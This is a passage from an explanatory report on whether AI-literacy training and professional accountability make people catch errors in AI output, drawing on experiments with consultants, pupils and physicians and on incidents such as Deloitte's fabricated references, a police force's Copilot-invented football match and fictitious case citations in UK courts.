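Both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, and the group that had the lesson did worst. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups may be due to chance, which would produce a gap this large about one time in 12 if the lesson made no difference.

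Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the lesson made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The times are consistent with that, since the people who had the lesson finished almost five minutes sooner than the others who used the model. A simpler explanation is that the consultants may have learned what most of the lesson taught, which was how to get good work out of GPT-4. Half an hour of evidence that the tool is useful could have weakened the effect of a caution about reasoning errors.

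The people who graded coherence didn't know which brand was right, and they gave higher marks to recommendations written with GPT-4 even when those were wrong. So a manager who read the consultants' work would have received more mistakes from the trained group than from the control group, and those mistakes would have been more convincing.

The experiment can't show how the lesson affected discernment, because GPT-4 was usually wrong on this case, so the consultants had little correct advice to accept. A lesson that merely made people trust the model more would look harmful here and helpful on a task the model did well. GPT-4 is also long out of date, although that matters less in a study of how people treat a wrong answer.

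A course in "AI literacy" can teach people both how to write better prompts and how AI output fails. These lessons have opposite effects on over-reliance, because the first gives people more reason to use the output and the second gives them more reason to doubt it. The 4D framework covers prompting under description and failures under discernment. Employers can't assume that a course that increased productivity also improved checking.

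*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more vivid short lesson. US adults played the part of a language model in training, picking the next word and choosing between replies, while a comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to a charity, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

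The role-play gave people 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the chatbot. The share persuaded fell for the charity and the hotels as well as for the dubious request, which looks like general scepticism. But among those who paid, people who had done the role-play gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). This could be a sign of discernment, although probably few people paid. Declining to donate isn't a mistake the way accepting a false boarding count is, so Fan and colleagues can't say how many errors the lesson prevented.

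### Practice in questioning answers

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then worked in small groups on prompts. For each prompt, they predicted whether it would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked another question.

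Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. The pupils didn't know this.

Trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils, and nearly as many of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%). When they did accept a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils.

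These results are more encouraging than the Estonian ones, since the pupils became more careful with poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished good prompts from poor ones when deciding which to accept, was 0.53 with training and 0.28 without, but a difference of that size could be chance.

The clearer change was in what pupils did about a problem. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower on tasks where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on tasks where they kept it. Trained pupils could rewrite a good prompt without scoring lower. The researchers suggest that the workshop strengthened the link between noticing a problem and doing something useful about it. In the 4D framework's terms, this is better evidence for teaching diligence than for teaching discernment.

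This diligence is limited, however, because neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against outside sources. An analyst who had attended the workshop might sensibly ask the chatbot how it arrived at 31,000 boardings a day, without checking the operator's statistics, and the chatbot could reply with a fluent account of the same wrong figure.

The trained and untrained pupils may also not have been comparable. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the trained pupils may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and the researchers excluded 19 more for not finishing all six problems. If the pupils who dropped out of the trained group were weaker or less interested than the rest, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

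To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers didn't collect the chats, so they judged whether an answer was likely to be good from the type of prompt alone. Because the test came only two days after the workshop, nobody knows whether the pupils still asked follow-up questions a month later.

### Trained physicians given wrong advice

Medical diagnosis is much closer to professional analysis than the tasks in the studies above, which involved pupils and puzzles. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, who had much more training than anyone in those studies. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

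Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physician's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

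Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians probably never saw the planted errors.

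The trial suggests that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training. It can't show that the training had no effect, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

Part of the gap in scores may not be over-reliance. One group had good advice on six cases and the other had it on only three. Physicians in the second group who spotted every planted error and went back to their own judgement would still have lacked good advice on the other three cases, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registration, treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias.

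A companion trial gives a rough idea of how useful the advice was. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomly assigned trained physicians in Pakistan to use either a language model or only conventional resources. The registered plan, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), called for at least ten hours of training, including strategies for evaluating output. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, in about the same time per case.

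If the physicians in the first trial who got flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they must have scored about 62% on the three with errors. That is well below 85%, but also well above the 42.6% that physicians in the companion trial scored without AI. The comparison is loose because the two trials involved different physicians and possibly different cases, but it shows why the first trial needed a third group working without AI. Without that group, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from following wrong advice and how much from not having right advice.

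The companion trial also provides a hint of under-reliance. The language model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Some physicians presumably didn't consult it, or did and then overruled a correct answer. Their training had covered evaluating output, but it evidently hadn't taught them to always recognise when the model's answer was better than their own.

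Both groups of Pakistani physicians in the companion trial had the training, so the trial measured how much the AI model helped trained physicians, but not how much the training helped. Physicians with the model gained 27.5 points after adjustment, and the trial's report concludes that AI education is critically needed. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model made almost no difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. The larger gain in the companion trial does not show that training helped, because the physicians in the earlier trial already scored well without AI and had much less to gain.

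In a third trial, physicians who had taken the course did better when the screen also indicated which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in half of the recommendations. Those who saw an accuracy rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

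### Telling people about errors or letting them meet some

Researchers studied over-reliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms for decades before people used chatbots for medical diagnosis. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little.

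It makes sense that simple practice would fail to reduce over-reliance. If a system is nearly always right, someone who works with it for a week will check it many times, find nothing wrong, and learn that checking is a waste of time. An analyst who practised on ten good memos would probably check the eleventh less carefully than the first.

Training that exposes people to an automated aid's failures might reduce over-reliance. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people operating a simulated process-control system. The aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Participants who had seen it give wrong advice during training later looked up more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses than those who had not.

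Failures during training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and some people still followed false advice. Because the experiment had only 24 participants, it is better evidence about how much people check than about whether training prevents errors. It qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism, because it suggests that training can change how much people check if it includes failures for them to catch.

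Under the earlier formula for when a check is worth the effort, encountering errors can help in two ways. It corrects people's estimate of p, the chance that a claim is wrong, if they had assumed it was close to zero. It can also raise q, the chance that a check finds the error, by teaching them where errors tend to be. A general warning affects only their estimate of p, and does so for right and wrong claims alike, which may be why the Estonian students became more sceptical of both.

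People can only learn from errors they know about. If an analyst practises on a memo with a planted error, such as a false boarding count, and never finds out they missed it, they'll conclude that the memo was fine. Training with planted errors but no feedback could therefore make analysts more trusting.

A study of a university course in data visualisation illustrates the risk. Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, had 42 students use a small language model that could run on their own laptops. The researchers wanted a model good enough to be useful but bad enough that students would regularly run into its mistakes. They randomly assigned students to three ways of using it in class:

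- **Reflection first:** students worked out their own approach before consulting the model.
- **Required verification:** students could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output against course materials and justify what they used.
- **Unrestricted use:** students could use it however they liked.

By the middle of the semester, students in the reflection-first and required-verification groups rated AI as less credible than they had at the start. Students with unrestricted use rated it as more credible, even though they used the same error-prone model. At the end, the average ratings, adjusted for students' initial ratings, were 5.65 for reflection first, 6.22 for required verification and 6.60 for unrestricted use. Only the difference between the reflection-first and unrestricted-use groups was statistically significant.

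So using a bad model doesn't automatically make people careful. Several students with unrestricted use wrote that the model's mistakes had made them more cautious, but one admitted relying on it too much. The students who had to think for themselves first could compare the model's answer with their own thinking. The tram analyst would have a similar advantage if they listed what an extension needs before opening the memo.

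Islam and colleagues measured what students believed about AI but did not count the errors they caught, so a lower credibility rating could reflect either discernment or scepticism. All three groups used the weak model, so the study also can't show that weak models teach better than strong ones, though some students were enthusiastic about the idea.

The lessons people draw from a weak model may not carry over to a better one. One student reasoned that if small models hallucinate this much, bigger ones must be even worse, but roughly the opposite is true. Someone trained on the obvious mistakes of a model that runs on a laptop could also come to expect all mistakes to be obvious, and the wrong claims in a leading model's memo won't look like that.

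The programmers described earlier caught more silent defects after seeing which of their solutions had failed. This is the most direct evidence that feedback on one's own checking might help, though practice alone could explain the gain. The programmers improved by choosing better checks rather than making more of them, and a course should aim for the same kind of improvement.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students didn't reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful. They recommend a similar approach, in which students learn about AI's limitations, practise on cases with AI, and get feedback by going over the results with faculty. The study didn't test this recommendation.

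Practice with errors and feedback therefore looks more promising than telling people to be careful, but the case for it rests on a few small studies and a plausible explanation. It also takes more work, because somebody has to find or plant the errors, confirm that everything else is right, and go through the results with each person. The proportion of errors needs thought too. Half of the advice in the Estonian and Pakistani trials was wrong, and an analyst who trained on memos like that might reject far too many claims in a memo where nine out of ten are right.

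### What a decisive trial would include

A trial that measured only how people handle wrong advice could give high scores to people who ignore advice whether or not it is right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an art task for non-experts in which misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34%. The people who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (correlation −0.42).

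The existing studies each lack something that matters:

| Study | Training | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text read for four minutes | Shorter text, random groups | Wrong and right advice separately, but with only 36 students |
| Candelon and colleagues | 30-minute lesson | No lesson, random groups | One case on which the AI was usually wrong |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Two-hour workshop | No workshop, groups by class | Poor and good prompts, with no outside fact-checking |
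| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 20-hour course | None without the course | Effect of flawed advice on trained people |
| Islam and colleagues | A semester of class activities | Unrestricted use, random groups | Beliefs about AI, with no count of errors |

A better trial could use memos like the one about the tram and randomly assign working analysts to four groups. The first would get no training, and the second would read a warning about AI errors. The third and fourth would review the same practice memos with planted errors, but only the fourth would then learn which errors they had caught and missed. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, which neither the programming study nor the French workshop could do.

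Everyone would then review new memos on subjects they know, in which about one claim in ten is wrong. Some of the errors should be of kinds that weren't in the practice memos. If trained analysts caught only the familiar kinds, their training would be useful only until the AI started making different mistakes. Some memos should also leave out something important, since a course that only teaches people to verify claims won't help them notice omissions.

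Besides measuring d′ and c, the researchers should record which sources people opened, to find out whether any improvement came from better judgement or from more checking. Another group would do the same analysis without AI, so that the researchers can separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice. The test should come weeks after the training and again several months later, during ordinary work if possible, because people who have just finished a course on AI errors will suspect they are being tested if the same researchers then send them a memo.

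Such a trial would have to be much larger than most so far. If scores varied as widely as they did in Estonia, it would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice. It would need fewer people if each had more than four errors to find. The cost would be modest for a government or large employer that is about to put thousands of people through a course.

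The transport department can test training on a small scale on its own. The ten memos on older tram projects, meant for estimating the AI system's error rate, could also serve as practice. The analyst could mark up each memo before seeing the list of its mistakes, then check which mistakes they missed and which sources would have revealed them. By the tenth memo, the department would have a rough idea of whether the analyst was catching more errors and how many correct claims they were striking out.

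## Whether being held responsible makes people check

An analyst who knows how to check a memo still has to spend an afternoon doing it, and most of the benefit goes to the city. Premise 4 is that being responsible for the result gives the analyst enough reason to check. Few people want their name on a false boarding count, but professionals have repeatedly vouched for AI-assisted work containing errors they could have found in minutes, and official records describe some of these failures in detail.

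### Deloitte's references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which welfare recipients can lose payments if they don't meet their obligations. The department wanted independent assurance that the framework's IT system was working as intended. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

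The department had agreed to one use of AI, the analysis of the system's code. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool built on older OpenAI models for two small jobs, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. The firm explained this in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law.

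The finished report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote and cited one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist, and it gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title. These details come from a journalist's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) published with its letters to the firm. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte later also removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge.

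Everyone on the team had taken training that covered the importance of reviewing AI output against source materials. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but not all. The team had given the AI tools the complete source list, so they could have compared the finished references with it without any knowledge of welfare law. That comparison should have exposed any work that wasn't on the list. But the team probably saw formatting citations as typesetting rather than analysis, and so didn't expect it to add new works.

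Christopher Rudge, an outside academic, caught the errors and took them to the *Australian Financial Review*. The newspaper contacted Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, disputed this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI was the cause. The firm had also acknowledged breaking its policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587.11.

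Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review, and on 26 September the firm sent a corrected version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In its covering letter, Deloitte described a new note on AI in the methodology sections. As described, the note concerned the code analysis, to which the client had agreed, and not the citation work that had gone wrong. The department's web page for the report records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

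Deloitte maintains that none of this affected its findings. That may be true, since Deloitte used the AI tools for this work after the review was over. But the department had paid for assurance, and a reader who finds a nonexistent book cited on five pages has less reason to trust the parts that are harder to check.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had barred them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. In a written assessment for the group, the police stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

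The force's chief constable, Guildford (2026), traced the error in a letter to Parliament. Together with the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), it gives this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager asks Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about Maccabi's last UK match and emails the result to the silver commander, who includes it in the operational plan |
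| 17 September | The intelligence manager repeats it at the first meeting of the operation's top command |
| 23 October | It appears in the written assessment for the safety advisory group |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs it came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force doesn't use AI and that the source was a Google search |
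| 9 January | He learns about the Copilot search |
| 12 January | He corrects his evidence |

Looking up the match to check the claim would have taken a minute, but nobody did it in the seven weeks between the search and the written assessment. After the first day, everyone received the claim from a colleague rather than from Copilot, so they had no particular reason to think of it as AI output.

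The force had formal safeguards. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that some material in the assessment had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. He concluded that the force therefore hadn't properly validated everything it relied on. The usual process might not have caught this error, though, because the intelligence manager had supplied it.

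The advisory group was the final check on the assessment. Its chair had asked the police for a clearer rationale and for information robust enough to support the decision, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group had failed to challenge what it received. The assessment began to lose credibility when the *Sunday Times* put some of its claims to the Dutch police, who had dealt with disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024 and didn't recognise parts of the account.

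The invented match probably didn't cause the ban. The group made its decision on 16 October after spoken briefings, and the match appeared in the written assessment a week later, when the group reconsidered. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in that document and traced only this one to AI. Another was the claim that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, when in fact someone had thrown a Maccabi fan into a canal. But the committee saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had also produced some of the Amsterdam claims, so AI may account for more of the inaccuracies than Cooke's list suggests.

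Cooke's explanation is confirmation bias. The commanders had come to see the visiting fans as the main danger, and they accepted material that fitted this view. If so, being held responsible may have made matters worse, because by late October the force had a controversial recommendation to defend.

Guildford retired in January after the Home Secretary and Downing Street said they had lost confidence in him (Police Professional, *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct*). In August, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure due diligence over the document. The watchdog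 stresses that its notices don't mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a stronger personal reason to check than most professionals, because they owe duties to the court and their opponents look for mistakes, but they still file invented citations. In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, a 2026 extradition judgment from the High Court in London, the judge added a postscript about two nonexistent cases that the Crown Prosecution Service had cited.

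A CPS lawyer filed the document containing the two citations on 3 June 2025. On 6 June, the Divisional Court warned the whole profession about such citations in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Six days later, the barrister on the CPS case, known as junior counsel, repeated the two citations in a second document. The court that considered whether to let the appeal go ahead didn't notice them either.

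The error came to light only in February 2026, when the opposing lawyers couldn't find the two cases in the usual databases. It later emerged that junior counsel had also failed to find them and had told the CPS shortly before. Being held responsible eventually made someone check, but about eight months late. The prosecution left the cases out of its next written argument without telling the court why.

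The CPS accepted that AI was the likely source, but said the critical failing was that the lawyer had not checked the document. Managers reviewed 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar problem. That is reassuring about the lawyer, but a long run of correct citations may lead even a conscientious person to stop checking.

The CPS reminded its extradition lawyers of their duties and judged a repeat unlikely. In November, however, Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the CPS had again cited a fictitious case. The court called this unsatisfactory but found that it had not affected the outcome.

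Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the fullest list of such cases. His database grew from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly numbers for 2026 have nevertheless fallen, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

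These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. They also miss some errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out invented citations that everyone missed or that a lawyer quietly withdrew.

The trend is also less certain than it looks. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, but the database grew by 1,622 over roughly the same period. Presumably about 230 of the additions were older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters may also rise as more cases are found.

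The counts also don't show whether professional responsibility helps. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) puts 64% of his British entries in that category and 18% in the category for lawyers. Lawyers may be more careful, but they may instead file fewer AI-written documents or be better at avoiding detection. Lee warns against using his figures to compare error rates.

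### Experiments on accountability

The incidents are all failures, so they can't show how often being held responsible makes people check. An analyst who finds the false boarding count before signing doesn't make the news. Testing the premise requires comparing people who are accountable with people who aren't on the same task.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran such an experiment in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students in a simplified flight simulator tracked a target and monitored gauges with the help of an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. The gauges were always right, so anyone who looked at them could catch the aid's mistakes.

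Some students were not accountable for anything. The others expected that afterwards they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they tracked the target. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. Students in these two groups missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't have this benefit.

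For the transport department, it therefore matters what the analyst is accountable for. A manager who asks only whether the memo will be ready by nine makes the analyst accountable for speed.

An earlier study, however, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already know that they are responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter can't add much by telling them. Those who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

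In both studies' tasks, the right answer was on a dial in front of the person, so anyone who looked would almost certainly see the error. Accountability only had to make them look. Looking is not enough to find most errors in an AI-written memo, and it was not enough to find the silent defects in the programming study. When programmers missed one of those defects, they had usually made extra checks already, and they needed a better idea of what to test rather than more pressure.

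Evidence from recent AI models is thinner. In the "I don't know" experiments, people using a chatbot gave more correct answers when offered a small payment for accuracy, but they seldom admitted ignorance. But being paid for each correct answer is different from having to explain oneself to another person. Researchers could test accountability more directly by giving analysts the same AI-written memo and telling half of them in advance that a manager would ask how they knew each important figure. They would also have to count the correct claims that analysts rejected, since someone afraid of blame can protect themselves by striking out anything doubtful.

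Auditing offers some evidence from real work, though not from work with AI. In 2009, the UK began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that several indirect measures of audit quality improved after the change, and that fees rose. But the rule took effect during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little change when US regulators later made firms disclose the partner's name. Signing personally may make people more careful, but this evidence doesn't justify relying on signatures as a safeguard.

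### Why a later sanction may work differently

The students in the simulator knew beforehand what they would have to explain. A lawyer who files an invented citation may be penalized months later, if anyone notices. Both are forms of accountability, but Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), gives reasons to expect different results.

They found that accountability makes people think more critically only under specific conditions. People have to learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be interested in how people reach a judgement rather than in any specific outcome. People who have to answer for a position they have already taken tend to look for reasons why it was right.

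West Midlands Police met hardly any of these conditions by the time of the written assessment, because the force had already made its recommendation and was under heavy public criticism. An analyst whose boss openly favours the tram extension is in a similar position, even before the memo arrives. The analyst could feel entirely responsible and still look for figures that support the extension.

A distant penalty is also a weak incentive even for someone who is purely self-interested. The earlier rule for when to check compared the cost of checking with the loss to the city. For the analyst's own interests, the comparison is

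p × q × r × S > k

where p, q and k are still the chance of an error, the chance that the check finds it and the cost of the check. The new terms are r, the chance that someone would otherwise discover the error and trace it to the analyst, and S, what that would cost the analyst. Take the same figures as before, with p at 10%, q at 50% and k at £20. If only one error in 50 ever comes back to the analyst, the penalty would have to be worth more than £20,000 to justify a single check. If a manager goes through a quarter of the claims with the analyst before the memo goes out, £1,600 is enough. For a claim the analyst already suspects, with a 47% chance of being wrong, it is about £340.

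So a department would probably gain more from asking about a few figures every time than from threatening dismissal. Such questions also come while there is still time to correct the memo. A severe penalty also gives people a reason to keep quiet about errors they discover. The prosecution dropped its two invented cases without telling the court, and Deloitte didn't tell its client that AI had produced the bad references. Neither organisation necessarily meant to deceive anyone, but people who expect to be punished for admitting an error will be slower to admit it.

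### What the law and the professions require

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, to the best of their ability, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, and of the context in which they use the system. The duty took effect in February 2025. In its November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the European Commission proposed that governments and the Commission encourage organisations to take such measures instead of requiring them to. Neither version requires employers to find out whether their staff catch errors.

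Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under a separate article, users of these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

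The Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A research agent that drafts a memo about a tram line probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

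Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and flawed advice still seems to have misled them. Article 14's provisions on design and the power to overrule the system are more promising, because they affect what an overseer can do.

Lawyers in England and Wales have a stricter rule. The Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on other people's research. In one of the two cases before the court, a solicitor had used 45 citations found by his client, 18 of which were to cases that didn't exist. The judges compared AI output to the work of a trainee, for which the supervising lawyer has always been responsible.

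This rule is more useful to a worried professional than "be diligent", because it specifies what to check against. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), is even more specific. It requires anyone submitting a filing to verify in it that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer making that statement knows before filing what they will answer for, much like the students who were accountable for accuracy.

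But the Tobosaru documents show that a clear duty can do little on its own. Junior counsel repeated the invented cases six days after the judges restated the duty. The judges thought that guidance wasn't enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make lawyers follow it.

### Blame without control

People can also be held responsible for errors they had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely influence. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators who had been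 working with confusing instruments.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because an official's signature makes a faulty system look safe and so makes it easier for an agency to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official. Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the job and that the planned oversight works.

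This objection applies to some of the incidents more than others. The prosecution lawyer could have searched for two case names, and Deloitte's team had the source list, so it would be odd to call them powerless. The objection is stronger when an error leaves no trace on the page. If the tram analyst had two hours, 100 claims and no reason to think about the depot, their signature would mainly show the city whom to blame.

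Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that somebody has to be answerable. A council can't question a language model about why it recommended the extension, or penalize it in any meaningful way. If nobody vouches for the memo, residents who lose money over a false forecast can't hold anyone to account. Everyone involved could blame the machine, as the CPS might have done, and nobody would have a reason to prevent the next error.

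The reply is sound, but it leaves open who should be held responsible, and for what. It doesn't have to be the most junior person. In Birmingham, the watchdog is investigating people at several levels, from a staff member alleged to have taken false information from AI searches to the former chief constable, who may have overseen the document. The Australian department sought its money back from Deloitte, which had chosen the tools and the deadlines, rather than from individual staff.

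A fair arrangement would make each person responsible for what they can control. The analyst could answer for checking the figures the recommendation depends on. The head of department could answer for the time allowed, access to the operator's statistics, and having tested the AI system on old projects. The analyst would also need the right to refuse to sign. If the memo arrives an hour before the council meets and the analyst has to sign it anyway, the signature is no assurance that the figures are right.

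### The cost of admitting to AI use

Being answerable also means being open about AI's part in the work, which the 4D framework calls transparency diligence. This openness can help other people decide what to check. If Birmingham's safety advisory group had known that the West Ham match came from Copilot, somebody might have looked it up.

However, people who disclose that they used AI lose some trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found this consistently across 13 experiments, in which people judged professors, analysts, managers and others who did or didn't disclose using AI. In one comparison, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% if the professor disclosed using AI for marking. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to people seeing work as less legitimate when AI had a part in it. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory,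 but it fell less among people who like technology or think AI is accurate.

People were trusted even less when someone else revealed their AI use. This gives them a reason to disclose it, but only if they expect to be found out. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission does, keeping quiet loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. For a competent memo with no invented books in it, the chance is probably far lower. The people whose AI-assisted work looks best therefore have the least reason to disclose, even though how good work looks is a poor guide to its accuracy.

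Readers aren't necessarily wrong to lose trust. A councillor who learns that AI wrote the memo should perhaps look at it more closely. But the bare statement "AI assisted with this report" lowers confidence in every claim equally, including those the analyst has confirmed. It makes readers more sceptical without helping them judge which claims to doubt, and it penalises careful analysts as much as careless ones.

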